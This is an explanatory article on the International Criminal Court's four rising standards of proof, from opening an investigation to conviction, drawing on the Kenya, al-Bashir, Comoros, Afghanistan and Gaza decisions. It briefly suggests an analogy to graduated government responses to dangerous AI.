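# Rising Standards of Proof at the International Criminal Court, and Whether Responses to Dangerous AI Could Follow Them

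## What are the Court's four thresholds, and what does each one permit?

The International Criminal Court is a permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and the crime of aggression. A United Nations conference adopted its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, in July 1998. The Court leaves a case to any state that is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it. Its officials need modest evidence to open an investigation, more to arrest a suspect, more again to hold a trial, and very strong evidence to convict. Governments might respond to dangerous AI in a similar way, opening an inquiry on thin evidence but halting training only on strong evidence.

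The Prosecutor gathers evidence and brings cases. The Court's eighteen judges work in three divisions. A Pre-Trial Chamber of three judges, or one for some decisions, supervises the early stages. A Trial Chamber of three hears the trial, and an Appeals Chamber of five reviews decisions from both. Under the Statute (International Criminal Court, consolidated text, 2021), a judge who took part in the pre-trial phase of a case may not sit on its trial, so the judges who send a case to trial do not decide its outcome there.

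### Standard and burden, situation and case

A standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be before a decision-maker may take a given step. The burden of proof determines which side must supply the evidence, and so which side loses if the evidence falls short. Article 66 of the Statute places the burden on the Prosecutor and sets the standard for conviction at proof beyond reasonable doubt.

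Investigation is the default only when a matter has been referred to the Court. After a referral by a state or the UN Security Council, article 53 obliges the Prosecutor to investigate unless he or she finds no reasonable basis to proceed. Under article 15, a Prosecutor who acts without a referral must conclude that there is a reasonable basis, and then persuade a Pre-Trial Chamber of it. In the International Criminal Court's *Decision Pursuant to Article 15 of the Rome Statute* (2010), which authorised an investigation in Kenya, the judges held that both articles set the same standard.

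A state or the Security Council refers a "situation" to the Court, meaning a set of events in a certain place and period, without a named suspect. In Kenya, the situation was the violence that followed the election of December 2007. Under article 14 of the Rome Statute, a state that refers a situation asks the Prosecutor to find out whether "one or more specific persons" should face charges. A "case" concerns a named suspect and specified crimes, and it begins once judges issue an arrest warrant or a summons. Until then, according to the judges who considered the Kenya situation, a situation contains only potential cases.

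| Threshold | Statutory wording | Who decides | Whom the decision-maker hears | What the finding permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis (articles 15 and 53) | "reasonable basis to believe that a crime within the jurisdiction of the Court" has occurred or is occurring | The Prosecutor; without a referral, also a majority of the Pre-Trial Chamber | Without a referral, the judges hear the Prosecutor and any victims who make representations | A full investigation: collecting evidence, questioning people, seeking help from states |
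| Reasonable grounds (article 58) | "reasonable grounds to believe that the person has committed a crime" within the Court's jurisdiction | The Pre-Trial Chamber | The Prosecutor | An arrest warrant, or a summons to appear |
| Substantial grounds (article 61(7)) | "substantial grounds to believe that the person committed each of the crimes charged" | A majority of the Pre-Trial Chamber | The Prosecutor and the suspect, with counsel; victims where the judges allow it | Sending the person to trial on the confirmed charges |
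| Beyond reasonable doubt (article 66(3)) | "convinced of the guilt of the accused beyond reasonable doubt" | The Trial Chamber | Both sides in full, with witnesses; victims where the judges allow it | Conviction and sentence |

The first two steps have conditions besides evidence. Before opening an investigation, the Prosecutor also considers whether the Court would have to leave the matter to a state, and whether there are substantial reasons to think that an investigation would not serve the interests of justice. For a warrant, arrest must also appear necessary to secure the person's appearance at trial, to protect the investigation or the proceedings, or to stop the person from continuing the crime. If a summons would be enough to bring the person to court, the judges may issue one instead. The Prosecutor has to meet the same standard of proof for a summons as for a warrant, so the choice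 between them depends on whether arrest is necessary.

### What rises from one step to the next

Each of the Court's four thresholds requires more confidence than the one before. The Kenya judges called the first, "reasonable basis to believe", the lowest evidentiary standard in the Statute. In the International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2010), about the arrest of Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, the Appeals Chamber ranked the other three in ascending order: reasonable grounds, substantial grounds, and beyond reasonable doubt. It reasoned that judges need certainty only at trial, by which time the Prosecutor has had a chance to submit more evidence. The Kenya judges gave a similar reason for the low first standard, which is that a Prosecutor who has not yet opened an investigation has only limited powers to gather information. Meeting each standard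 gives the Prosecutor some of the means to meet the next.

What has to be shown also gets narrower. An investigation requires only that a crime seems to have occurred, whoever committed it. For a warrant, the crime must be tied to a particular person. To send a case to trial, the Prosecutor must support each charge separately. Carnero Rojo, a lawyer at the Court, explains in the lecture *ICC Statute Article 61* (2017) that this means specifying the time and place of the alleged crimes and the precise form of the suspect's participation. If the Prosecutor describes an event too vaguely, the judges treat it as not charged. At trial, the Prosecutor must prove guilt, which normally includes intent and knowledge.

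This narrowing matters a good deal between the first step and the second, where the wording barely changes ("reasonable basis", "reasonable grounds"). The Kenya judges considered the first standard lower, but they mainly emphasized its different purpose, because individual criminal responsibility is not yet at stake when an investigation opens. A prosecutor can be almost sure that a massacre took place without having evidence against any particular officer.

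The suspect's chance to answer also grows at each step, though less evenly. There is no suspect at the first step. At the second, the Prosecutor applies for a warrant without the suspect taking part, so a person can be arrested before the judges have heard from them. Carnero Rojo notes that in the Kenya situation the Court refused to give potential suspects a hearing before it issued a warrant or summons. After the arrest, a court in the arresting country checks that it has the right person and that the police followed proper process, but it may not ask whether the warrant was justified. Once in The Hague, the suspect can apply for release, which the Pre-Trial Chamber must grant unless it is satisfied that the conditions for the warrant still hold.

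The suspect's first real opportunity to contest the accusation is the confirmation hearing, where the Pre-Trial Chamber decides whether there will be a trial. The suspect may object to the charges, challenge the Prosecutor's evidence and present their own. The challenge is limited because the Prosecutor may rely on documents and summaries and need not call the witnesses who would testify at trial. Judges may also hold the hearing without a suspect who has fled. At trial, the accused can question the prosecution's witnesses, call others, raise defences, or stay silent without this counting as a sign of guilt.

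### A massacre and a commander

In an invented example, soldiers in a war between two states enter a village and kill two hundred civilians. The village lies in a country that has joined the Statute, and neither side's courts act. The Prosecutor has satellite images of burnt houses, a report from an aid organisation and written statements from survivors in a refugee camp. This evidence does not identify a unit, let alone an officer, but it may still provide a reasonable basis to believe that someone committed the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians. Neither a state nor the Security Council has referred the matter, so the Prosecutor asks the Pre-Trial Chamber to authorise an investigation, and it does.

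Investigators now interview the survivors properly and obtain radio logs from a cooperating government. The logs place one brigade, commanded by a colonel, in the village that morning. Nothing suggests that he fired a shot or gave the order. But under article 28, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known of them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The logs show that his headquarters received two reports of shooting at civilians. He may have read them, or a clerk may have filed them unread, and at this step the Prosecutor does not have to rule out the second possibility. If the colonel also has a passport and contacts abroad and could use them to flee, arrest looks necessary and the judges issue a warrant.

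A year later the police of a third country arrest him. The Prosecutor brings two charges, one for the killings and one for taking hostages in the next village. At the confirmation hearing the defence produces a map that places another brigade in that village on the day of the hostage-taking. The judges confirm the first charge and decline the second, and the warrant lapses for the second. The Prosecutor may bring that charge again with additional evidence.

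At trial the clerk and the colonel's deputy both testify in person, and their accounts conflict. Everybody in the courtroom accepts that this brigade carried out the massacre. If the judges still have a reasonable doubt about whether the colonel knew or should have known, they must acquit him. The acquittal would not mean that the investigation or the warrant was a mistake, because the evidence at each of those steps had to support a different proposition.

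### Four undefined phrases and a dispute about the Prosecutor

The International Criminal Court noted in its Kenya decision that neither its Statute nor its Rules and Regulations define any of the four standards, including "substantial grounds". These texts also give no percentages. The judges have had to work out the meanings themselves from dictionaries, human rights case law and comparisons between the phrases, and they have not always agreed. In the al-Bashir case, a Pre-Trial Chamber refused a warrant for genocide in March 2009. Eleven months later, the Appeals Chamber reversed that decision because the Pre-Trial Chamber had, in effect, demanded proof beyond reasonable doubt.

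The judicial check at the lowest threshold came out of a dispute over the Prosecutor's power. The International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared an early draft of the treaty, had let only states and the Security Council bring matters to the Prosecutor. Many governments wanted the Prosecutor to be able to act *proprio motu*, on his or her own initiative, a power that Chigowe (2022) counts among the revolutionary aspects of the Statute. But the US government feared politically biased prosecutions of its troops, and Inter Press Service quoted its ambassador for war crimes issues, David Scheffer, on his concern about "a prosecutor who would act on his or her own authority."

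The United Nations' *Proposal submitted by Argentina and Germany* (1998) sets out the compromise in a single page dated 25 March. The Prosecutor could use information from victims, organisations or any other reliable source, but could not begin an investigation until a Pre-Trial Chamber agreed that there was "a reasonable basis to proceed". A refusal would not be final if new facts turned up. Article 15 repeats most of that page nearly word for word. According to Inter Press Service, French officials signalled that they might drop their objections if the compromise won approval. The Kenya judges later called the compromise the decisive factor in the acceptance of article 15.

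The safeguard did not satisfy everyone. In the record of the United Nations' *10th meeting of the Committee of the Whole* (1998), held at the Rome conference that June, Nigeria's delegate called the checks inadequate and said the Prosecutor's office could become "a law unto itself". Turkey's delegate expected a deluge of political complaints. Kenya's delegation in Rome was also among the opponents. But Hans-Peter Kaul, for Germany, argued that the choice of what to investigate would be political if only states and the Security Council could start proceedings. South Africa's delegate said that the Pre-Trial Chamber could act as a "screening or filtering mechanism". Kaul later became a judge of the Court and sat on the bench that decided the Kenya request.

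This history explains an oddity in the table. Judges must authorise an investigation only when the Prosecutor acts without a referral, because that is where the drafters feared abuse. The requirement does not depend on the strength of the evidence. If a state or the Security Council refers exactly the same facts, the Prosecutor may investigate without the judges' authorisation.

The upper three thresholds originated in a different paper, on the basic stages of a criminal case, which fourteen delegations, including those of the United States, France, Britain and Germany, put forward two days after the Argentine-German page (United Nations, 1998). They proposed a warrant on reasonable grounds, followed by surrender to the Court, a hearing to confirm the charges, and the trial. For the hearing they suggested requiring a "prima facie case", roughly a case strong enough on its face to call for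 an answer, but noted in a footnote that the idea needed clearer expression. The final Statute requires "substantial grounds to believe" instead.

### The earlier tribunals

The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, which the Security Council had set up in the 1990s, had no such hearing. As Carnero Rojo describes it, the Prosecutor submitted an indictment to a single judge, who decided in the suspect's absence whether to confirm it and, if so, issued an arrest warrant. The United States and Australia initially wanted a similar procedure for the new Court, while France and Argentina wanted a hearing with the suspect present. The paper of the fourteen delegations decided the question in favour of a hearing, and the Appeals Chamber has since confirmed that the drafters deliberately rejected the indictment procedure.

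Judges at the older tribunals thus approved the charges and the arrest in one decision, based on the Prosecutor's statements and documents. The drafters of the Rome Statute split this into two decisions. Only the Prosecutor and the judges are involved in the decision on arrest, but the suspect also has a say in whether there will be a trial, which requires a higher standard of proof.

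## How much evidence does it take to open an investigation?

Anyone may send the Prosecutor an allegation, and the office reads it without first applying a standard of proof. Claus Molitor (2026), the head of its preliminary examination unit, said in *Preliminary examinations and investigations* that the office receives about 160 submissions a day, or 5,000 a month. His staff set aside those that plainly fall outside the Court's jurisdiction, such as complaints about events before July 2002, and forward those that concern a situation already under investigation. Some of the rest lead to a preliminary examination, in which the Prosecutor reviews the available information to decide whether to investigate.

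The Prosecutor has few powers at this stage. He or she may ask states, UN bodies and private organisations for information and receive written or oral testimony, but may not gather evidence as an investigator would. There is also no deadline. Molitor says it takes one to two years to find a reasonable basis, though the examination of Colombia lasted seventeen. In 2006 a Pre-Trial Chamber asked how the examination of the Central African Republic was going. The then Prosecutor answered, but told the judges that the breadth and scope of the examination were for him to determine. Matthew Cross, an appeals lawyer in the Prosecutor's office, recounts the exchange in a chapter of Bergsmo and Stahn's *Quality Control in Preliminary Examination* (2018).

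### What the Prosecutor must find

To move from a preliminary examination to an investigation, the Prosecutor applies article 53(1), which sets out the reasonable-basis test in paragraph (a). The crime must be one that the Statute lists, and it must have been committed after the Statute took effect for the country concerned. It must also normally have been committed on a member state's territory or by a member state's national.

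Under paragraph (b), the Court must be able to take the resulting cases. It cannot if a state is already dealing with them genuinely, or if they are not grave enough. Since there are no suspects yet, the Prosecutor has to judge this from likely cases, defined by the groups of people and the incidents an investigation would focus on. In Kenya, parliament had twice rejected a bill to set up a special tribunal, and the domestic courts had dealt only with minor offences, so no state was pursuing the leaders the Prosecutor had in mind. The judges assessed gravity by the scale and nature of the crimes, how the perpetrators committed them, and their effect on victims.

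Under paragraph (c), by contrast, the Prosecutor looks only for reasons why an investigation would not serve the interests of justice, and never has to show that it would. According to Cross, no Prosecutor had decided not to proceed on that ground by 2018.

The drafters wrote article 53 as the general provision on starting investigations, while a different working group handled article 15, which covers investigations the Prosecutor opens without a referral. The Rome conference ended before anyone had reconciled the two texts. Rule 48 of the Court's Rules of Procedure and Evidence now links them by requiring a Prosecutor who acts under article 15 to consider the factors in article 53(1)(a) to (c).

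### "A sensible or reasonable justification"

The Kenya request of November 2009 was a Prosecutor's first attempt to open an investigation without a referral. Violence after the country's election had killed as many as 1,220 people and driven about 350,000 from their homes. Jalloh's case note on the decision, *International Decision, International Criminal Court, Decision on the Authorization of an Investigation* (2011), observes that most of the supporting evidence came from tentative reports by non-governmental organisations. The judges therefore had to decide whether such second-hand material could be enough to authorise an investigation.

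ICC Pre-Trial Chamber II decided that an investigation could open on evidence that supported several conclusions, as long as one reasonable conclusion was that a crime had occurred. In the al-Bashir appeal, the Appeals Chamber had said that a Prosecutor who wants an arrest warrant need not disprove every other reasonable conclusion. Pre-Trial Chamber II reasoned that the same must be true of opening an investigation, which has a lower standard. The judges did not expect the information to be "comprehensive" or "conclusive", because the Prosecutor had only conducted a preliminary examination. They used the dictionary meaning of "reasonable", which is fair and sensible, and required "a sensible or reasonable justification" for believing that a crime had occurred.

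Earlier decisions of the Court had equated the standard for arrest with "reasonable suspicion" in the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights takes this to mean facts or information that would satisfy an objective observer that the person concerned may have committed the offence. The Kenya judges declined to apply that test to the opening of an investigation because it exists to protect people from wrongful detention. Opening an investigation detains no one, and there may be no "person concerned" at that stage. The judges instead read the standard in light of their review's purpose, which was to keep the Court out of "unwarranted, frivolous, or politically motivated investigations".

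Ventura (2013), in *The 'reasonable basis to proceed' threshold*, argues that the standard for opening an investigation is practically indistinguishable from the standard for arrest. In his view, the difference is that a warrant also requires evidence linking an individual to the crime. Cross agrees, citing the Russian version of the Statute, which is as authoritative as the English and uses the same words for both standards. He also doubts that anyone can explain in practice how a "reasonable basis" differs from a "reasonable ground", when judges already struggle to distinguish a reasonable ground from a substantial one.

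This is a minority position, and the Prosecutor's office had suggested to the Kenya judges that the standard for opening an investigation was lower. Ventura and Cross still think that an investigation is easier to open than an arrest warrant is to get, but they think this is because the Prosecutor has less to prove, while the required degree of confidence stays the same. Calling the standard "the lowest" may lead people to think that it requires almost no evidence. Cross insists that it requires some factual foundation, and that an allegation that would amount to a crime if true is not enough by itself.

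### Judge Kaul's dissent

Two judges authorised the Kenya investigation. The third, Hans-Peter Kaul, would have refused it, although he agreed with his colleagues that the threshold was "quite low" and did not doubt that people had committed murder and rape across Kenya. He objected that these were ordinary crimes, which Kenyan courts should try, rather than crimes against humanity.

The Statute defines a crime against humanity as part of an attack on civilians that follows a "State or organizational policy". There was no proof of a policy at the top of the Kenyan state, so the decision depended on what counts as an organisation. Jalloh explains that the majority accepted any group, whatever its formal nature, that could adopt and carry out a policy of attacking civilians on a wide scale. Kaul thought that the organisation had to share some characteristics of a state. He examined the violence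 region by region and found no such organisation behind it. He feared that a looser definition would widen the Court's reach almost indefinitely and leave it "hopelessly overstretched".

The dispute was about the legal definition of crimes against humanity. Under the same standard of proof, the same reports supported an investigation on one definition but not on the other.

Even under a low standard, Kaul wanted judges to make a "full, genuine and substantive" assessment of every element of the crime, and he warned against accepting fragmentary information "just because the standard is low". The Prosecutor had suggested that an investigation might supply some of the missing information. Kaul replied that this possibility was not enough, and that judges who accepted it would become a rubber stamp.

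### How closely should the judges look?

Later judges left the Kenya standard in place but disagreed about how much work they should do themselves. In October 2011 another Pre-Trial Chamber authorised an investigation in Côte d'Ivoire, where fighting had also followed a presidential election. The majority gave the Prosecutor a month to submit any information he had on possible crimes between 2002 and 2010. Judge Silvia Fernández de Gurmendi dissented in part. She accepted that the judges and the Prosecutor must apply the same standard, but did not think the judges should repeat the Prosecutor's preliminary examination.

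In January 2016, the court's judges authorised an investigation into the 2008 war between Georgia and Russia. Judge Péter Kovács agreed that it should go ahead, but criticised his two colleagues for not examining the material independently enough. Judicial control, he wrote, "entails more than automatically agreeing with what the Prosecutor presents".

His colleagues in the majority, however, had not accepted all of the Prosecutor's conclusions. She had decided that some of the allegations fell short of the standard because she doubted the reliability of the information. They thought she had "acted too restrictively", since only an investigation could have produced the kind of material she was asking for. Judges who review a request may therefore find the Prosecutor too cautious as well as too eager, though the governments that insisted on judicial review in 1998 had been worried about overeagerness.

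### When the Prosecutor refuses

Judges have limited power over a refusal to investigate, because they cannot run an investigation themselves. If the Prosecutor turns down a referral, whoever made it, whether a state or the Security Council, can ask a Pre-Trial Chamber to review the decision under article 53(3). The judges may then ask the Prosecutor to reconsider. If the refusal rests solely on the interests of justice, they may also review it on their own initiative, and the refusal takes effect only if they confirm it.

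The leading dispute began in May 2010, when Israeli soldiers boarded a flotilla heading for Gaza and killed ten people on the *Mavi Marmara*, a ship registered in the Comoros. The Comoros, a member of the Court, referred the raid to the Prosecutor, then Fatou Bensouda. In November 2014 she found a reasonable basis to believe that soldiers had committed war crimes, but she declined to investigate because she did not consider the potential cases grave enough.

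In July 2015 two of the three judges on a Pre-Trial Chamber asked the Prosecutor to reconsider, with Kovács again dissenting. The majority held that a Prosecutor at this stage should accept allegations unless they are "manifestly false", and that the assessment does not require any complex analysis. They said that unclear or hard-to-establish facts are a reason to open an investigation.

Cross considers this reasoning circular. The Statute lets the Prosecutor investigate only once the information meets a standard, and if a lack of information were a reason to investigate, the standard would have no effect. He writes that the Prosecutor must evaluate the information she receives and does not have to believe in aliens "merely because someone tells her so".

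The objection is sound as a general rule, but the majority had a better case on the flotilla than the objection suggests. Bensouda had already found that the alleged war crimes met the standard. Their gravity was still in question, and the accounts conflicted, for example on whether soldiers had fired live rounds before boarding. A Prosecutor who is not yet allowed to gather evidence has no good way to settle such a conflict. Cross acknowledges that the judges had also mentioned a reasonable inference that at least one crime had occurred.

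The litigation went on for another five years. The Appeals Chamber declined to hear Bensouda's appeal, and in November 2017 she confirmed her refusal and rejected the judges' view of the standard. The Comoros went back to court. In September 2019 the Appeals Chamber ruled that a Prosecutor who reconsiders must follow the judges' interpretation of the law, but that she weighs the facts herself and makes the final decision. Bensouda refused a third time that December. In September 2020 the Pre-Trial Chamber declined to ask her to reconsider again, although it still found errors in her reasoning.

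### The Afghanistan appeal

In April 2019, a Pre-Trial Chamber rejected Bensouda's request to investigate in Afghanistan. The judges accepted that there was a reasonable basis to believe that war crimes and crimes against humanity had occurred, but they saw little prospect of success and concluded that an investigation would not serve the interests of justice. On 5 March 2020, the Appeals Chamber reversed this decision and authorised the investigation.

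It held that judges who receive a request under article 15 need only ask whether the facts give a reasonable basis to believe that crimes have occurred, and whether the potential cases appear to fall within the Court's jurisdiction. It left gravity, the role of national courts and the interests of justice to the Prosecutor. This considerably narrowed the judges' review, since the Kenya judges had examined gravity and the role of national courts at length.

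In passages that Molitor quotes, the Appeals Chamber also based the Prosecutor's duty to investigate after a referral on the word "shall" in article 53. Article 15 uses "may", so judges cannot impose an investigation on a Prosecutor who has not asked for one. In a policy paper on completing its work in a situation, the ICC Office of the Prosecutor (2021) likewise treats a decision not to seek authorisation as discretionary.

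| | After a referral | On the Prosecutor's own initiative |
|---|---|---|
| If the article 53(1) conditions hold | The Prosecutor must investigate | The Prosecutor may ask for authorisation |
| Judges' review before an investigation opens | None | Whether the facts support a crime within the Court's jurisdiction |
| Judges' review if the Prosecutor declines | They may ask for reconsideration | None |

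The word "may" allows a situation to meet the criteria for an investigation without one being opened, as Nigeria shows. In December 2020 Bensouda announced that the situation there met the criteria, but no request to the judges followed. In April 2026 the office signed a cooperation agreement with the Nigerian authorities, and in June Molitor still listed Nigeria as a preliminary examination, the only one in progress.

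### Do the judges have anything left to review?

A sceptic could say that judicial authorisation is now a formality. The Prosecutor chooses the material, no suspect is there to contest it, and the judges must accept it as sufficient if it reasonably supports the conclusion that crimes occurred, even if it also supports other conclusions. Since 2020 they have not had to consider gravity. Prosecutors have asked for authorisation seven times and received it every time, although the Afghanistan request succeeded only on appeal. No majority of judges has ever refused a request because the evidence of crimes was too weak.

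That record is hard to interpret, because a Prosecutor who expects a review has a reason to bring only well-supported requests. The Kenya request followed almost two years of preliminary examination and came with 39 annexes. Nobody knows which requests Prosecutors would have made if they had not needed permission.

The low standard of proof leaves judges little room to reject a request as unproven, but they can still reject or limit it as a matter of law. In the Kenya situation, ICC Pre-Trial Chamber II asked the Prosecutor for clarification before deciding. It found his description of the period too vague and defined it as running from June 2005, when the Statute took effect for Kenya, to the date of his request. It also limited the investigation to crimes against humanity because he had offered nothing on other crimes. Judge Kaul accepted the low standard but dissented because he found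 that the facts did not fit the legal definition of the crime.

The more serious gap is that many investigations never come before the judges at this stage. The judges last authorised one under article 15 in 2021, for the Philippines. On 12 March 2026, the Prosecutor's office opened an investigation into the deportation and persecution of Belarusian civilians (Parliamentarians for Global Action, 2026). It did not need the judges' agreement because Lithuania had referred the situation. Belarus has not joined the Court, but the office found a reasonable basis to believe that part of the crimes had taken place in Lithuania, which has. The office had also identified potential cases that the Court could take (Doughty Street Chambers, *International Criminal Court opens investigation into Situation in Belarus & Lithuania*, 2026).

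On the same day, the office closed an examination that Venezuela had requested, finding no reasonable basis to believe that US sanctions had led to crimes within the Court's jurisdiction. The internal guidance for such decisions, the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Policy Paper on Preliminary Examinations* (2013), predates the Comoros and Afghanistan rulings and was still "under revision" in June 2026.

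## How much evidence does it take to issue an arrest warrant?

Once an investigation is open, the Prosecutor can gather evidence properly, and some of it may point to a particular person. To have that person arrested under article 58 of the Rome Statute, the Prosecutor must show a Pre-Trial Chamber that there are reasonable grounds to believe the person committed a crime and that arrest appears necessary, for example because the person may flee. Even strong evidence is not enough for a warrant if the person will certainly come to court and poses no danger.

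The application names the person and the crimes, states the alleged facts, summarises the evidence and explains why arrest is needed. In *Article 58*, a commentary on the provision, Hall and Ryngaert (2015) write that the Prosecutor may submit any kind of material he or she thinks will convince the judges. The judges check that the crimes fall within the Court's jurisdiction, but they consider whether a national court is already handling the case only if there is an obvious reason to do so. If both conditions for a warrant are met, the judges must issue it, and Hall and Ryngaert see no room for political considerations.

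### The need for arrest

Judges may order an arrest to secure the suspect's appearance in court, protect the proceedings or stop a continuing crime. For the last purpose, they have to predict what the suspect will do next, as a regulator would have to predict the course of a training run before ordering a provisional halt. Arrest only has to "appear" necessary for one of these purposes, so the condition is fairly easy to meet. The warrant that eventually charged Omar al-Bashir, Sudan's president, with genocide lists all three purposes in one sentence without elaborating on any of them.

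A suspect who receives a summons instead of an arrest warrant stays free and comes to court on a set date, possibly under conditions such as a travel restriction if national law provides for them. The Prosecutor asked for summonses for all six suspects in the Kenya situation, including Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, who both later became president.

The judges cannot choose to issue a summons, the milder measure, on their own initiative. Opinio Juris' *A Brief Note on Arrest Warrants and Summonses at the ICC* (2024), a blog post by a special adviser to the Prosecutor, quotes the Appeals Chamber's ruling on this in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. Judges who receive an application for a warrant can only grant or refuse it. They must refuse it if they think arrest is unnecessary, even if the evidence of the crime is strong.

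### Hearing one side

The judges hear only from the Prosecutor, so the suspect and the suspect's government often do not know about the application. A suspect who was warned in advance could disappear. The Court kept its first warrants sealed until it had verified that victims and witnesses were safe.

The judges can still question the Prosecutor. In the al-Bashir case they took almost eight months to decide. They held a closed hearing in October 2008, requested more material, received it in November and held another hearing in February 2009. But with no defence lawyer present, they had to think of innocent explanations themselves, and the litigation was about what they should do if they found one.

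### Genocidal intent in Darfur

The Prosecutor applied for al-Bashir's arrest on 14 July 2008. *The ICC Appeals Chamber Decision on the Warrant of Arrest* (Mohamed, 2010) describes this as the first time the Court had pursued a sitting head of state. The application contained three counts of genocide, five of crimes against humanity and two of war crimes, over attacks by Sudanese forces and allied militias on the Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa peoples of Darfur, in western Sudan. The Prosecutor alleged that these forces had killed at least 35,000 civilians outright between 2003 and 2005, and that another 80,000 to 265,000 people had died slowly from the conditions of their displacement.

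Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Without that intent, the same killings may be crimes against humanity or war crimes. People who plan a genocide rarely write their purpose down, and the Prosecutor relied entirely on inference from the pattern of the attacks, official statements and the treatment of survivors in the camps.

On 4 March 2009 all three judges of the Pre-Trial Chamber agreed to issue a warrant for crimes against humanity and war crimes. Two of them refused to include genocide because they saw other explanations for the evidence. Any government effort to conceal what happened in Darfur might have been meant to hide war crimes. The war, and the two million people already displaced by mid-2004, could explain the bad conditions in the camps. The majority read the official statements, three of them allegedly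 by al-Bashir himself, as suggesting an intent to persecute these groups, not to destroy them. They held that because genocidal intent was "only one of several reasonable conclusions", the evidence fell short of reasonable grounds.

The majority took this test from the Prosecutor's own application. According to the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Prosecution Document in Support of Appeal* (2009), a footnote in the application quoted Yugoslavia tribunal case law, under which an inference of genocidal intent must be the only reasonable one available. The Prosecutor added in the footnote that this was the standard for a conviction and that a lower one applied to a warrant. He wanted to show that his evidence would be good enough even for a trial. The majority accepted his account of the law but held him to the trial test, which delayed the genocide counts by sixteen months.

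Judge Anita Ušacka dissented. She thought the majority was in effect asking for proof beyond reasonable doubt, when genocidal intent needed only to be one reasonable inference from the evidence. She concluded that it was.

### Why "the only reasonable conclusion" is the trial standard

The Pre-Trial Chamber allowed the Prosecutor to appeal on this question, and on 3 February 2010 the International Criminal Court's Appeals Chamber unanimously agreed with him. It reasoned first that an arrest warrant has a lower standard of proof than a trial or a conviction, so judges deciding whether to issue one should not demand the proof needed for those later steps.

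The Appeals Chamber then turned to the European test of "reasonable suspicion", which the Pre-Trial Chamber had equated with reasonable grounds. It quoted the European Court's definition from a 1990 case against the United Kingdom and italicised "may" in the phrase "may have committed the offence". An observer can be satisfied that a person may have committed an offence while also thinking that they may not have.

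The majority's test requires genocidal intent to be the only reasonable conclusion, so the Prosecutor has to disprove every other reasonable conclusion. Doing that would leave no reasonable doubt, which is the standard for conviction.

To issue a warrant, judges need to find that a reasonable judge could conclude from the evidence that the suspect had genocidal intent. The 2009 majority required this to be the only conclusion a reasonable judge could draw. A reasonable doubt about intent means that a reasonable judge could also conclude that the suspect lacked it, so the majority's test could be met only if there was no reasonable doubt.

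In an invented example, a governor orders buses to take five thousand members of a minority out of a border town, and two days later the front line reaches it. Investigators have his written order and the drivers' accounts. He may have wanted to get rid of these people, which could be the crime of forcible transfer, or he may have known that fighting was coming and moved them to safety, which the laws of war allow. Both readings are reasonable. The table shows the result under each of the two tests for this evidence, and for weaker and stronger evidence.

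| Evidence | What a reasonable judge could conclude | Is expulsion a reasonable conclusion? (warrant) | Is it the only one? (conviction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An anonymous accusation with no details | Nothing about his purpose | No | No |
| The order and the drivers' accounts | Expulsion or evacuation | Yes | No |
| Also a letter, written before the buses left, promising the houses to settlers for good | Expulsion | Yes | Yes |

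Under the majority's test, the governor could not be arrested until investigators had found the letter. By then they would have had enough evidence of his purpose to convict him.

Two Sudanese organisations defended the majority before the Appeals Chamber. Article 58 says that judges must be "satisfied" that there are reasonable grounds, and the organisations took this to mean that judges must be certain such grounds exist. A judge can be certain that there are good grounds for suspicion while remaining unsure about guilt, and at one point the majority worded its test this way. In the next paragraph of its decision, however, it dropped the distinction and said that it would reject the genocide counts if genocidal intent was only one of several reasonable conclusions. The Appeals Chamber found that the majority had then assessed the evidence by that rule, which is a higher standard than Article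 58 sets.

### The second warrant

The Prosecutor had asked the Appeals Chamber itself to find reasonable grounds for the genocide charge and order the warrant, but the Chamber declined and sent the question back to the Pre-Trial Chamber. Writing two weeks after the judgment, Mohamed acknowledged that the appeal might seem to have achieved little, since the Pre-Trial Chamber could still refuse and the Prosecutor could have tried to add genocide later, when the judges confirmed the charges. She still thought the appeal was worthwhile, because otherwise the stricter test would have affected later cases, including those about other crimes. She also worried that Pre-Trial Chambers might take the reversal as a call to defer to the Prosecutor.

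The ICC's *Second Warrant of Arrest for Omar Hassan Ahmad Al Bashir* (2010) followed on 12 July and covered all three counts of genocide. The judges wrote that they had reached their finding on his intent "on the basis of the standard of proof as identified by the Appeals Chamber". They were deciding on the same application from July 2008, so this was close to an experiment in which only the standard changed, except that the bench had changed too and Ušacka no longer sat on it.

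The footnotes to the warrant show how little evidence can be enough on a single point. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that government forces had at times contaminated wells and water pumps, and cited one report by Physicians for Human Rights that mentioned three incidents. For the finding that the forces had encouraged other tribes to settle on the victims' land, they cited one statement from a witness whom no defence lawyer had questioned. A trial court would want much more evidence before relying on either point to convict someone of genocide.

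Mohamed thought that probably nobody would ever carry out the warrant against al-Bashir, who was still in power. But the Philippines handed over its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, within a week of the court issuing his warrant in March 2025.

### The warrants over Gaza

Judges can also apply the standard correctly and accept only some of the alleged crimes. On 21 November 2024, a Pre-Trial Chamber issued warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. It found reasonable grounds to believe that both men were responsible for starving civilians as a way of waging war, which is a war crime, and for three crimes against humanity: murder, persecution and other inhumane acts (UN Geneva's *ICC issues arrest warrants Netanyahu Gallant and Hamas commander* (2024)).

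The Prosecutor had also asked for the warrants to include extermination. According to the ICC's public statement, *International Criminal Court issues arrest warrants* (2024), the judges could not determine from his material, which covered the period up to 20 May 2024, that all the elements of extermination were present. They did find reasonable grounds to believe that murder had occurred in relation to the same victims, civilians who had died for lack of food, water and medical supplies. The standard of proof was the same for both crimes, but the Prosecutor had more to prove for extermination, which also requires that the deaths form part of a mass killing of civilians. DW reported that a third warrant, issued the same day for Mohammed Deif, the commander of Hamas's armed wing, did include extermination.

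Outsiders cannot tell which element the judges thought was missing. Just Security, an online legal forum, noticed "conspicuous gaps" between the crimes in the Prosecutor's request and those in the warrants. The application and the decision on the warrants are confidential, according to Opinio Juris' *The PTC Decisions on Israel’s Legal Challenges to the Arrest Warrants* (2024), and at the time the public had only the Court's press release and the Prosecutor's announcement.

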